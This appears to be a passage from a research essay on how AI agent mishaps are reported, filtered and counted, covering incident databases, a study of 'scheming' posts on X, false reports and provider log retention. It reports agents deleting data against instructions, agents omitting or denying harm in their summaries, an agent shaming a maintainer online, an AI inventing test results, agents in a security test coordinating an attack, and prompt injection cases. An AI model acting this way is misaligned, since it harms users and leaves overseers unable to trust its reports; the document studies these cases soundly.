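In the invented example, the disclosure filter removes 95% of the wiped databases that reach it, more than any other filter. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that searches posts on X for signs that AI systems pursue hidden goals, gives several reasons why real victims stay silent. Developers at companies may be unable to share transcripts because of confidentiality, and less technical users may not recognise that the behaviour is worth reporting. The posts that remain come from people who understand the technology, have an account on X and saw something dramatic. The study concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that only developers' internal monitoring could show by how much.

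Confidentiality affects some workplaces more than others. Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all ran their own organisations, and Baude was writing about his own notes, so none of them needed a manager's permission to post. The best-known case inside a large company, the AWS outage, became public through a leak. Banks and hospitals might have just as many mishaps per session, but their staff are less free to talk about them, so the published stories could easily give the impression that mishaps mainly happen to founders and people working alone.

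Embarrassment is harder to measure, but many users would have something awkward to admit. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and some 62% of users have used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. If the agent then deletes something, a user who reports it honestly has to mention having turned off the safeguard. Crane and Grigorev both drew criticism for their setups, which may discourage other victims from posting.

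Fear of blame probably affects which incidents people publicise. Someone who told an agent not to touch a database can blame the agent if it does, but someone who gave it full access and left it unsupervised would look bad themselves. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent agents that broke an explicit rule, relative to those that simply used the access they had.

Researchers have different incentives, and the problems they report are very different from those in recorded incidents of real-world harm. Wang and colleagues separated 72 such incidents from 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products. Prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or email, accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 real cases.

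Prompt injection may hurt more people than publicised cases show, because attackers who steal data through an agent try to leave no sign of it, and victims who never notice can't report it. Owners do tend to notice data loss, which is the most common harm, accounting for 32 of the 72 real cases. Its lead may partly reflect how often agents delete things and partly how easy deletions are to see.

### The appeal of a confession

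Some failures are also much easier to share than others. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter its users, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. The fault affected nearly everyone and was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post. Complaints spread on X, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it.

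Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives with severe delusions that seemed to follow long conversations with ChatGPT. Those accounts led to magazine articles but no comparable response from OpenAI. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this problem was probably harder to fix, but they also suspect that long individual stories put less pressure on the company than thousands of similar posts. They argue that many serious flaws affect only a few users, in ways that don't make a popular post.

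The most shareable part of an agent mishap is often the agent's confession. Crane wrote that he wanted readers to look beyond the "surface story" of deleted data to the failures of two vendors, but he ended his post's title with "It Confessed in Writing". Journalists also put the confession in their headlines. Live Science quoted a line from it. Gizmodo's article was more sceptical, and linked the agent's tone to the obsequiousness of consumer chatbots, but its headline was *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*. A dispute about access token permissions would have attracted far fewer readers.

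Publicised cases make confessions look like a normal part of agent mishaps. The PocketOS agent wrote its confession only after somebody asked it to explain itself, so the user already knew about the damage. Mishaps that nobody detects can't produce a confession. In the sessions that Wang and colleagues ran, agents often left out or denied the harm. An agent might well omit a deletion from its summary and then apologise at length when the user asks about it, but only the apology is likely to make the news.

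Confessions can also mislead people about causes, because a list of violated rules suggests that the agent knowingly broke them. But when Wang and colleagues had another model review 164 harmful sessions, it found none in which the agent's text had named the hazard before the harmful step. They identified disregard for an explicit instruction as the main cause in only 7 of the 72 real cases. More often, the agent acted on the wrong target (23 cases) or took a drastic step that nothing required it to check first (21).

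This matters for anyone choosing a safeguard. Wang and colleagues tested rebuilt cases that the models often got wrong. For all five models, following each tool output with a note that named the hazard and its consequence worked better than repeating the rule more firmly. Repeating the rule seems sensible if the problem is defiance, but harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions. With the note, harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

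### Getting into a database

A publicised mishap may still be missing from a database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit a case after happening to read about it. A story in the English-language press reaches many potential contributors. The story of Baude's deleted notes spread from the United States to a Saudi newspaper in five days, but a similar case involving a professor in Riyadh would probably be less likely to reach an American database. Some contributors do use translation tools to look for foreign cases.

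*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Wang and colleagues' collection includes 53 incidents involving Anthropic's products, 50 involving OpenAI's and 22 involving Google's. They think these counts probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI also include incidents from the companies' own safety tests, so a company that publishes its test failures looks worse than one that keeps them private. Kumar and colleagues likewise report that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in their registry.

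The last filter is scope, which depends on the database's purpose. Wang and colleagues verified 244 incidents but kept only 199 for possible reconstruction. They excluded cases in which the vendor's infrastructure had failed or the agent's owner had intended the harm, because neither kind resulted from a bad decision by the agent. This rule was sensible for studying decisions, but it would remove relevant cases from an estimate of how much disruption agents cause.

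### The deleted television season

Attribution can also err the other way, when people blame an agent for something it did not do. On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a report in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. Unnamed sources had told the paper that a production company gave an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted a fully edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown and a delayed premiere, but its press officer did not know of any AI involvement.

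TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the season, but the launch moved to 2027. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported all this on 19 October.

By then the first version had spread. On 15 October, Tom's Hardware had included TV4's finding in the text of *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, but the headline contradicted it. Utley (2026) followed a day later with *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*. Anyone who collected cases by headline would have counted an agent mishap.

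Priestley gives no details of how TV4 reached its conclusion, and no outsider has published the server's logs. A broadcaster might also prefer not to embarrass its production company. Still, TV4's denial is stronger than Amazon's, because TV4 ruled out AI altogether, while Amazon disputed only the blame. Only anonymous sources contradict TV4, so the season doesn't belong in a count of agent mishaps unless better evidence appears.

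False reports of agent mishaps are easier to find than real ones that were blamed on people. The claim about the Swedish agent was in the news, so TV4 had a reason to check it and journalists had something to correct. If a company wrongly records an agent's deletion as an employee's mistake, there is no news story for anyone to challenge.

### Could false reports make up for missing ones?

Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents and used AI models to compare each record with the most detailed source available, such as a post-mortem or the victim's own account. They confirmed 168 records as they stood and another 76 after corrections, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven stayed unconfirmed, and only two, including the Swedish case, conflicted with the sources.

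This check is good at catching journalists' mistakes but much worse at catching a victim who makes something up. A screenshot of a chat is easy to fake, because anyone can edit the text of a web page before taking the picture. A person can also tell a model to confess to something that never happened and leave the instruction out of the screenshot. How often people fake evidence of agent mishaps is unknown.

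Exaggerated reports are probably more common than invented ones, and they can be honest mistakes. Someone who has just lost a database may believe that the backups are gone too, as Crane did at first. Such a report adds a real mishap to the count but overstates its severity.

Rebuilding a case can show whether the reported mechanism is plausible. Wang and colleagues made 108 reconstructions of 96 incidents, nearly all with a control version that removed the supposed cause. Current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the control versions. The researchers reproduced the harm in 89% of the 108 reconstructions when they included older models and revised reconstructions. These results make most of the stories believable, but they can't prove that a particular person lost particular files.

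Failing to reproduce a harm proves little. In a reconstruction based on the deletion of an Amazon environment, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 30 repeated sessions. But the public reports about Kiro, the agent involved, describe the damaging action and very little of what led up to it, so the reconstruction may have left out whatever made the agent act.

Suppose, then, that some public cases are false. For the total to come out right by accident, the false reports would have to equal the missing mishaps. If *p* is the reporting probability and *f* is the share of records that are false, this happens only when

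**f = 1 − p**

In the invented example, about 1.9% of wiped databases reach the count, so about 98% of the records would have to be false to offset the missing cases. Wang and colleagues found contradictions in 0.8% of their records, and the false share would be 3.6% if all the unconfirmed records were false as well. Even if their check missed nine out of ten false reports, only about 8% of the records would be false. That would inflate the total by about 9%, whereas the true number of wiped databases in the example is more than 50 times the number recorded. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that even a database that overcounts some incidents is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

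False reports distort the count more in small categories. The expected number of records for silent wrong edits was 0.09, so a single invented case would be about 11 times the expected number of genuine ones. But someone inventing a report to get attention is unlikely to choose a minor error such as a misplaced decimal point. False reports have to appeal to the same readers and journalists as true ones, so they will tend to describe sudden, spectacular losses, such as the deletion of an entire television season a month before its premiere. They therefore add to the kinds of mishap that the public count already overstates.

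## What can incident databases and rising counts show?

Once a mishap becomes public, projects that count incidents have to decide whether each new article or post describes a new event, one already recorded, or nothing that belongs in the collection. They make this decision so differently that their totals are hard to compare. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online chart, lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, found 698 incidents in five months of posts on X. The OECD's monitor has more than 14,000 entries.

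| Collection | Raw material | Who sorts it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Articles that people submit | Human editors | 1,460 incidents by mid-2026 |
| OECD monitor | Clusters of news articles | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-2026 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Security advisories, research, press and court records, older databases | A human curator and a second reviewer | 487 records by September 2026 |
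| ROGUE-AI | Results of web searches | AI models, with a person for cases they can't settle | 253 incidents by October 2026 |
| *Scheming in the wild* | Posts on X | Language models | 698 incidents, October 2025 to March 2026 |

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor cover incidents involving every kind of AI, from car crashes to deepfake scams, so anyone interested in agents has to filter the entries first.

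### Human editors and automatic sorting

The AI Incident Database is modeled on the shared accident records that helped make flying safer. Anyone can submit an article through a web form, and editors review it before it enters the database. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) counted 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, drawn from 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports each. The main advantage of having editors is that they group reports by event, so 58 articles about one event add only one to the total.

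A few people submit most of the reports. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 submissions by mid-2026, an average of 40 each. But Richards and colleagues found that most people submit one report while a handful submit hundreds. The most active contributors are current or former editors. The count therefore depends partly on how much time a few people have and which stories interest them.

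Editors also have little information besides press coverage. Since 2023 they have recorded public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of the incidents added between then and March 2025 had one.

Some events are hard to count because their boundaries are unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped officials to wrongly accuse families of fraud. It is unclear when the faulty algorithm came into use or when the harm can be said to have ended. An editor could reasonably record the scandal as one incident or record a separate incident for each family.

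A single software fault can harm many people in the same way. Paeth and colleagues describe a proposal to file such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. If a coding agent mishandled Windows directory junctions and fifty users lost their files, the total might rise by only one. Grouping repeats this way is sensible for learning about causes, but it makes the total a poor count of victims.

The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news platform and uses language models, without editors, to sort each cluster into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so an article published a week after the first reports may create a second entry for the same event.

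Coverage of agent mishaps often lasts longer than four days. Grigorev lost his database on 26 February 2026, and a discussion of it appeared on Hacker News on 6 March. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 11 posts on X about one deleted home directory over 90 days, and 7 about one wiped drive over 32 days. News articles may appear closer together than posts, but lawsuits and retrospectives can lead to new coverage months later.

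Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the trend, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A rise from one case to three could easily be chance.

### Can a database at least give a minimum?

Mengesha and colleagues call the recorded cases a "hard lower bound", on the grounds that true harm can't be smaller than the harm already on record. This is true of harm, but what a database holds is records. Suppose that a share *p* of mishaps becomes public, and that each public mishap produces *d* records on average. The database then holds *d* × *p* records for every real mishap, so its total is a minimum only if

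**d × p ≤ 1**

The OECD search gave 77 records for three cases, or about 26 records per case. At that rate, the number of records would exceed the true number of cases once more than about 4% of cases became public. The share that becomes public is surely below 4% for silent spreadsheet errors and surely above it for fatal crashes of driverless cars. For deleted company databases, it could be either.

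Human editors at the AI Incident Database keep *d* close to 1, so its count is safer to use as a minimum. But one entry can cover many harms. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries that matched their question about self-harm. Their software, which uses a language model, estimated how many harms each entry covered, for a total of 10,014 to 110,025.

Almost all of that came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. Neither is a count of harmful replies to people in distress, so this figure isn't a firm minimum. That doesn't matter here, because the team's separate estimate of 4 million harmful replies is far higher.

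The best minimum count for agents comes from records that someone has checked individually against their sources. Of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues verified and judged eligible for reconstruction in ROGUE-AI, 72 caused harm in real use. The others were 89 attacks demonstrated by researchers, 28 incidents from AI companies' own tests and 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports. It is therefore fairly safe to say that agents caused at least about 70 harmful incidents between January 2025 and October 2026. This minimum is consistent with a true total of 700 or 700,000.

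### Two catalogues of agent incidents

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry from 17 kinds of source. They linked probable duplicates by their identifiers, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every link. That reduced 602 candidates to 487 records, each with a supporting quotation from a source. Nearly all of the 184 records with realised harm became public in one of two ways:

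| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to or by a vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 202 records of field attacks and failures include 179 harmful events, while the 285 records of disclosures and demonstrations include 5. In those 5, research affected outsiders. One demonstration, for instance, ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

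The overall share of harmful records, 38%, therefore depends mostly on how many vulnerabilities security researchers have published. Another 100 that had harmed nobody would lower the share to 31%, although agents would be no safer.

Kumar and colleagues base their main results on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Harm occurred in 24% of these, but the figure moves a great deal when they leave out sources:

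| Records included | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Without the largest source | 81 of 261 | 31% |
| Without the ten largest sources | 67 of 166 | 40% |
| High-confidence records only | 70 of 314 | 22% |

The largest source is Embrace The Red, an independent security research site. None of its 75 records involves realised harm, so leaving them out would noticeably raise the share of records that do. The ordinary margin of error for that share, 20% to 29%, doesn't account for several records coming from the same site. When Kumar and colleagues allowed for this, the range widened to between 15% and 38%, and they warn that even this may be too narrow.

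Kumar and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents. A long list of vulnerabilities is good for that business, so their choice of what to include deserves some caution. The labels are more reassuring, since the team marked 280 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations as having caused no realised harm. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choice, so it is unclear how often two people working independently would agree.

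Wang and colleagues used AI models to do most of this work for ROGUE-AI. Models searched the web in six rounds, screened the results and checked each incident against its sources. Two models from different companies then labelled each incident independently, and a third settled the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. One of the researchers read 30 random incidents and agreed with the final attacker and root-cause labels for all of them.

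Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 eligible incidents, more than any other kind of agent. The catalogue counts each incident once, whatever its size, so one user's deleted photos count as much as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents in an OpenAI security test had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The count of eligible incidents in ROGUE-AI also more than doubled, from 63 for 2025 to 136 for 2026, even though the 2026 figure stops in October. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while those with one rose from 50 to 59.

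Agents may be going wrong on their own much more often, but part of the growth may reflect what AI companies chose to publish. The totals for the other groups imply that about 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker came from the companies' own tests. Web searches may also find recent stories more easily than those from early 2025. Wang and colleagues don't adjust the figures for how much people used agents, which was not the purpose of their catalogue.

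### 698 incidents from posts on X

*Scheming in the wild* presents the largest collection of agent misbehaviour, drawn from posts on X rather than press reports. Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched for posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a chat, and contained a word that suggested misconduct or alarm, such as "sandbagging" or "yikes". The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund paid for the work.

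| Stage | Number left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed screening by a cheap AI model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Incidents after merging duplicates | 698 | 78% |

The team defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, those that differ from what the user, deployer or developer wants. "Scheming-related" is much broader and also covers behaviour that is misaligned or covert but not both, as well as possible precursors to scheming. For example, an agent that deletes a folder against instructions and openly reports it can count as scheming-related.

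Many of the 698 are therefore ordinary mishaps, including Grigorev's lost database and the AWS outage. Others are not, such as the case of an AI system that invented the results of a trading test, which is dishonest but need not involve an agent acting on anything.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored the posts. A post gets a 5, the lowest passing score, if it has clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and an innocent explanation is less likely, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. If every score were one point too high, the total would drop to 182.

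The incident that scored 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used programming library. An agent proposed a change to the code, a volunteer maintainer rejected it, and the agent published a blog post shaming him by name. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which contained no request for anything like that.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand, and the team compared their ratings with those of nine AI models. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two experts scored 0.70 with each other. Claude scored 0.77 with their joint rating, the highest of the nine models. This is decent evidence that Claude uses the scale much as an expert would, although choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts slightly inflates its score.

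The check is much weaker evidence of how many of the 895 posts passed by mistake. The team picked the 52 to include examples of every behaviour, whereas only about 1 in 200 of the screened posts passed, so even a tiny error rate could account for many of the passes. If Claude wrongly passed 1 in 400 of the irrelevant posts, about 460 of the passes would be false, or about half the total, and a test on 52 posts could not detect such a rate. A hand check of 100 posts drawn at random from the 895 would have been more informative.

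Merging duplicates worked well for the biggest stories. The software grouped 112 posts about one person whose emails an agent had deleted, and counted them as one incident. Merging worked less well for five posts about Replit, which the team split into five incidents because they covered more than 60 days. Yet in its own notes the team described one post as a round-up, one as a later report of the same database deletion and one as a follow-up on a wiped codebase.

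That leaves two events. One of them, the loss of more than 1,200 executives' records during a code freeze, is apparently the July 2025 deletion of Lemkin's data, which happened three months before the study period began. The effect on the total is small, but reviewers looked only at groups of three or more posts, so similar errors may remain in smaller groups.

### What could explain a fivefold rise?

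The team found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32 days, 4.9 times as many. The increase is too large to be due to chance, and it can't be due to a change in standards because the same model scored every post.

Incidents grew much faster than two measures of online discussion, which suggests that the increase wasn't simply due to people talking more about AI misbehaving. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

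A regression also shows a rise, though a smaller one. Incidents grew by about 47% a month before adjustment and about 27% a month after adjustment for the daily volume of both kinds of post. The adjusted rate amounts to a roughly 2.6-fold increase between the first and last 32 days. More talk about AI could therefore account for part of the rise but probably not all of it.

These comparisons don't adjust for how much people used agents. Suppose that by the end of the study, X users ran three times as many agent sessions as at the start, and a user whose agent misbehaved was 1.6 times as likely to post a good screenshot. Recorded incidents would rise 4.8-fold even if agents were no more likely to misbehave.

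Both changes are plausible. The study period included the launches of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and of several new coding models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. New products bring in new users, and early users of agents like to post about them. Their posts also provide a different kind of evidence, since a post that shows an agent's commands on the screen can score 5, while a complaint about a chatbot's tone just adds to the negative posts. A shift from complaints about tone to posts that show commands would raise the incident count faster than the volume of posts.

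A single story can also change posting habits. The 112 posts about the deleted emails count as one incident, but they showed a large audience that a screenshot of a disobedient agent gets attention. Some of the people who saw them may then have posted about mishaps they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

The dates also show when people posted rather than when the agent acted. The public learned of Kiro's part in the December AWS outage only on 20 February 2026, so that event could enter the data only in the final weeks. Such delays can make a rise look steeper or shallower, depending on which old incidents surface.

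The team concedes most of this. It writes that the increase might come from more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave, and that its method can't reliably track that tendency over time. Mylius is also one of Mengesha's co-authors, so the team already knew the case against inferring risk from raw counts. Even so, the 4.9-fold rise appears in the abstract, and the main discussion of other explanations comes much later.

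Critics have focused on the word "scheming" and on OpenClaw. Satyen K. Bordoloi, writing for the Indian technology site Sify, argued that the report relied on its language instead of its data to make its case. A video summarised in Summify's *Can AI “Scheme”?* claims that posts about OpenClaw account for most of the data and that language models guess the next word and don't plan.

The OpenClaw claim is partly right. One OpenClaw story supplied an eighth of the 895 posts, but only one of the 698 incidents, and the team's published examples also involve Claude Code, Gemini, Codex and Grok. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 according to the team and in January 2026 according to the video. Recalculating the trend without OpenClaw would show how much of the rise depends on it. Even if the rise disappeared, that would still be a finding about agents, because a popular new product that deletes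 people's emails causes real mishaps.

The complaint about language is harder to dismiss. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming to early attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and attributed human traits to the animals. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues cite that criticism and accept that the agents behind the deleted databases and the AWS outage may have misunderstood their instructions or the consequences of their actions. An agent's motives hardly matter when counting mishaps, because the files are lost either way, but they matter a great deal when interpreting the 4.9-fold rise as a measure of scheming.

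### Correcting for use

Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for chatbots and self-harm shows what a better trend requires. From 2024 to 2025, harmful replies rose about 1.7-fold and the conversations in which one could occur about 3-fold. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the change in harm per use:

**1.7 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.57**

Each conversation was therefore a little over half as likely to go wrong as it had been a year earlier.

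The result depends on several proxies for data that are not public. The team started with ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed 18% were American, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the figure up to include other chatbots. That gave about 34 million weekly American chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the team applied that rate to users of all the chatbots.

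To estimate the number of harmful replies, the team multiplied the number of these conversations by the share of undesired responses, which it worked out from OpenAI's test results. It used 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% from October. The fall in harm per use therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's own reported improvement, which the team also applied to other companies' chatbots. If those chatbots had all stayed at 60%, the average for 2025 would be about 44% instead of 33%, which is still an improvement on 2024 but a much smaller one.

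Annual totals also obscure changes within the year. By Mengesha and colleagues' figures, chatbots gave about 31,000 undesired replies a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, because the number of users had grown sevenfold while the share of undesired replies had fallen by slightly more than a factor of seven. In July 2025, just before the improvement, the weekly number was probably near 150,000. Comparing the two annual totals therefore shows rising harm, even though the weekly number fell steeply in the second half of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such reversals.

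The exercise covers conversations, and an agent that can delete files may have a very different record. A similar estimate for agents would require the number of sessions and the share that end in a mishap, both measured the same way over time.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts to correct incident counts for growth in use across advanced AI as a whole. Its lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit if insurers came to see those risks as manageable. The analysis combines several measures of incidents, including entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and the content and accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic acted against. It compares these with measures of use such as active users and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

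When the analysts left out one or two of the data series at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations, but the size of the fall is much less certain. Incidents in the database roughly doubled while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of the two fell by 91%. The only comparison that takes both numbers from one company divides OpenAI's moderation actions and reports by ChatGPT messages, and that ratio fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025.

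OpenAI's figures have their own bias, since a company that looks harder for violations will find more of them. The 91% figure is an even weaker measure of safety, because spending grew far faster than a small group of volunteers could have expanded their reading. The ratio would have fallen in the same way if press coverage and volunteers' time had failed to keep pace with the use of AI, even if the systems went wrong just as often.

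## Who can see the logs, and what have they shown?

When an agent deletes a database, several companies' computers may log the command automatically, even if nobody complains and no volunteer has time to read the news about it. But each company records only part of the event, and few of these records leave the company that holds them.

### One command, five sets of records

The PocketOS deletion is a useful example because four companies had a part in it. PocketOS put the agent to work, Cursor made the program it ran in, Anthropic supplied the model and Railway hosted the database. In a setup like this, a destructive command usually takes the following path:

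1. The user types a request. The agent product adds its standing instructions and parts of the project's files, and sends the text to the model provider.
2. The model's reply contains a tool call, such as a shell command.
3. The product runs the command on the user's computer.
4. The command sends a request to the hosting company, along with an access token.
5. The host checks the token, deletes the data and returns a confirmation.
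6. The product adds the confirmation to the conversation and sends everything to the provider again, so that the model can choose the next step.

The provider therefore receives a command's result only if the agent keeps working. If the user closes the program after the fifth step, the provider has a record of a deletion command but not of whether it ran.

| Where the record is | What it can show | What it usually lacks |
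|---|---|---|
| User's computer | The commands that ran there and the files that remain | Files the agent erased, and events on other companies' servers |
| Deployer | What access the agent had, who approved it and what the damage cost | The model's exact settings and the provider's recent changes |
| Agent product | The instructions, the permission settings, each tool call and its output | What the loss meant to the business |
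| Model provider | The text that went to the model and the text that came back | Whether the last command ran, and what happened afterwards |
| Cloud host | The time, the token, what was deleted and whether a backup exists | Whether an agent sent the request, and what the user had asked for |

Whether each party has these records depends on its settings, its contracts and sometimes the mishap itself. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and changed the system until the machine was unusable. A log stored only on that computer would have been hard to read afterwards.

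Model providers hold the broadest records. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, over 80% of deployments depend on three of them, so a few companies receive the text of most agents' work. But they often can't tell what the agents' commands did. Hosting companies know what happened to the data, but they can't distinguish an agent's deletion from any other. A reliable count of deleted databases would need both kinds of record, matched by time or by a shared identifier. Anthropic and Railway, for example, would have to exchange customers' data, which would be a serious step for either company.

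One company can also hold nearly all the evidence. In the AWS outage of December 2025, Amazon made the agent, employed the engineers and ran the servers, so it could join up the records without asking anyone else for logs. But this is of little use to the public if Amazon keeps the result, and outsiders still have to choose between unnamed employees' accounts and a press statement.

### What an investigation needs

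Counting a mishap takes less evidence than explaining one. Somebody has to establish only that the agent ran a command the user did not want and that the command caused loss or disruption. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need more to explain a mishap, including activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

A full activity log contains the standing instructions, the user's messages, the files and web pages the agent read, any reasoning text the model produced, and every action with its time. Ezell and colleagues also want separate logs for the software around the model, since a filter can fail while the model works as intended. System documentation should identify the exact model version and list recent changes, and access to that version lets investigators run it again. Tool information should cover what each tool could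 do, how the agent got its login details, and the tool's state before and after the event.

For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the three kinds of evidence would answer different questions:

| Evidence | Question it could answer | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Had the agent read anything showing that the volume held live data? | Cursor and Anthropic |
| System documentation and access | Does the same model make the same choice when someone repeats the task? | Anthropic, and Cursor for its own software |
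| Tool information | What powers did the token carry, and could the customer undo the deletion? | Railway |

Railway published much of the tool information, so the missing undo window on the agent's route is now well understood. The activity log is still private, apart from what Crane posted. The agent's confession cannot replace the log. Even the reasoning a model writes before it acts is imperfect evidence, because Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

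Ezell and colleagues' case study of the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot shows how little outsiders can establish without these records. The public evidence was unusually good, because security researchers had described the attack and Microsoft had issued an advisory. Ezell and colleagues still could not determine whether the model had mistaken the attacker's hidden instructions for the user's, or had told them apart and followed the attacker's anyway. These two failures may need different fixes, so outsiders who don't know which occurred can't judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate.

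The paper recommends that incident reports include a redacted log, and that developers and deployers keep the full version for investigators who ask. It also recommends keeping logs longer for agents with riskier jobs, such as making financial decisions or shopping through a user's accounts. This seems sensible, but the company that decides what counts as risky also pays for the storage and might be held responsible for what the logs show.

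### How long the records last

Providers keep many logs for only a limited time. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers zero data retention, meaning they did not store those customers' conversations unless the law required it.

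In June 2026, Anthropic tightened its data retention rules for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists them, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to the 5.2 versions of November. The company keeps prompts and replies from these models for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The rule also applies when customers use the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse is visible only across many requests.

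Businesses with sensitive data objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that the company was backing away from the requirement under pressure from these customers, and that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. The headline goes further than the terms do. As of November, 30 days is still the default, with two alternatives for organisations that can't accept it:

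| Terms for Anthropic's most capable models | Who can use them | Where the conversations are stored |
|---|---|---|
| Default | All commercial customers | At Anthropic, for at least 30 days |
| Temporary zero retention | Eligible customers, for internal business applications | Nowhere at Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026 | Organisations with strict privacy or regulatory duties | Optionally, in cloud storage that the customer controls |

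Keeping logs for 30 days is long enough to investigate a wiped database, which the owner usually notices within minutes, but too short for a wrong price that nobody spots until the end of the quarter. By the time someone asks whether an agent made the change, the provider may have deleted the conversation that could show it. Scheduled deletion therefore removes evidence of the same inconspicuous mishaps that rarely reach the press. It can also remove evidence of large ones. A log kept for 30 days would have expired about five weeks before the public learned of Kiro's part in the AWS outage.

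Zero retention probably has a similar effect on workplaces. The organisations with the strongest case for it handle confidential data, and their employees are among the least free to post about a mishap. If an agent deleted a bank's records, the incident could be missing from both the news and the provider's logs. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a record would at least exist, but the customer would decide who else could read it.

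Anthropic runs real-time checks even on traffic it does not store. In principle, the company could keep a count of what those checks flag without keeping the conversations, but then nobody could check later how many of the flags were mistakes.

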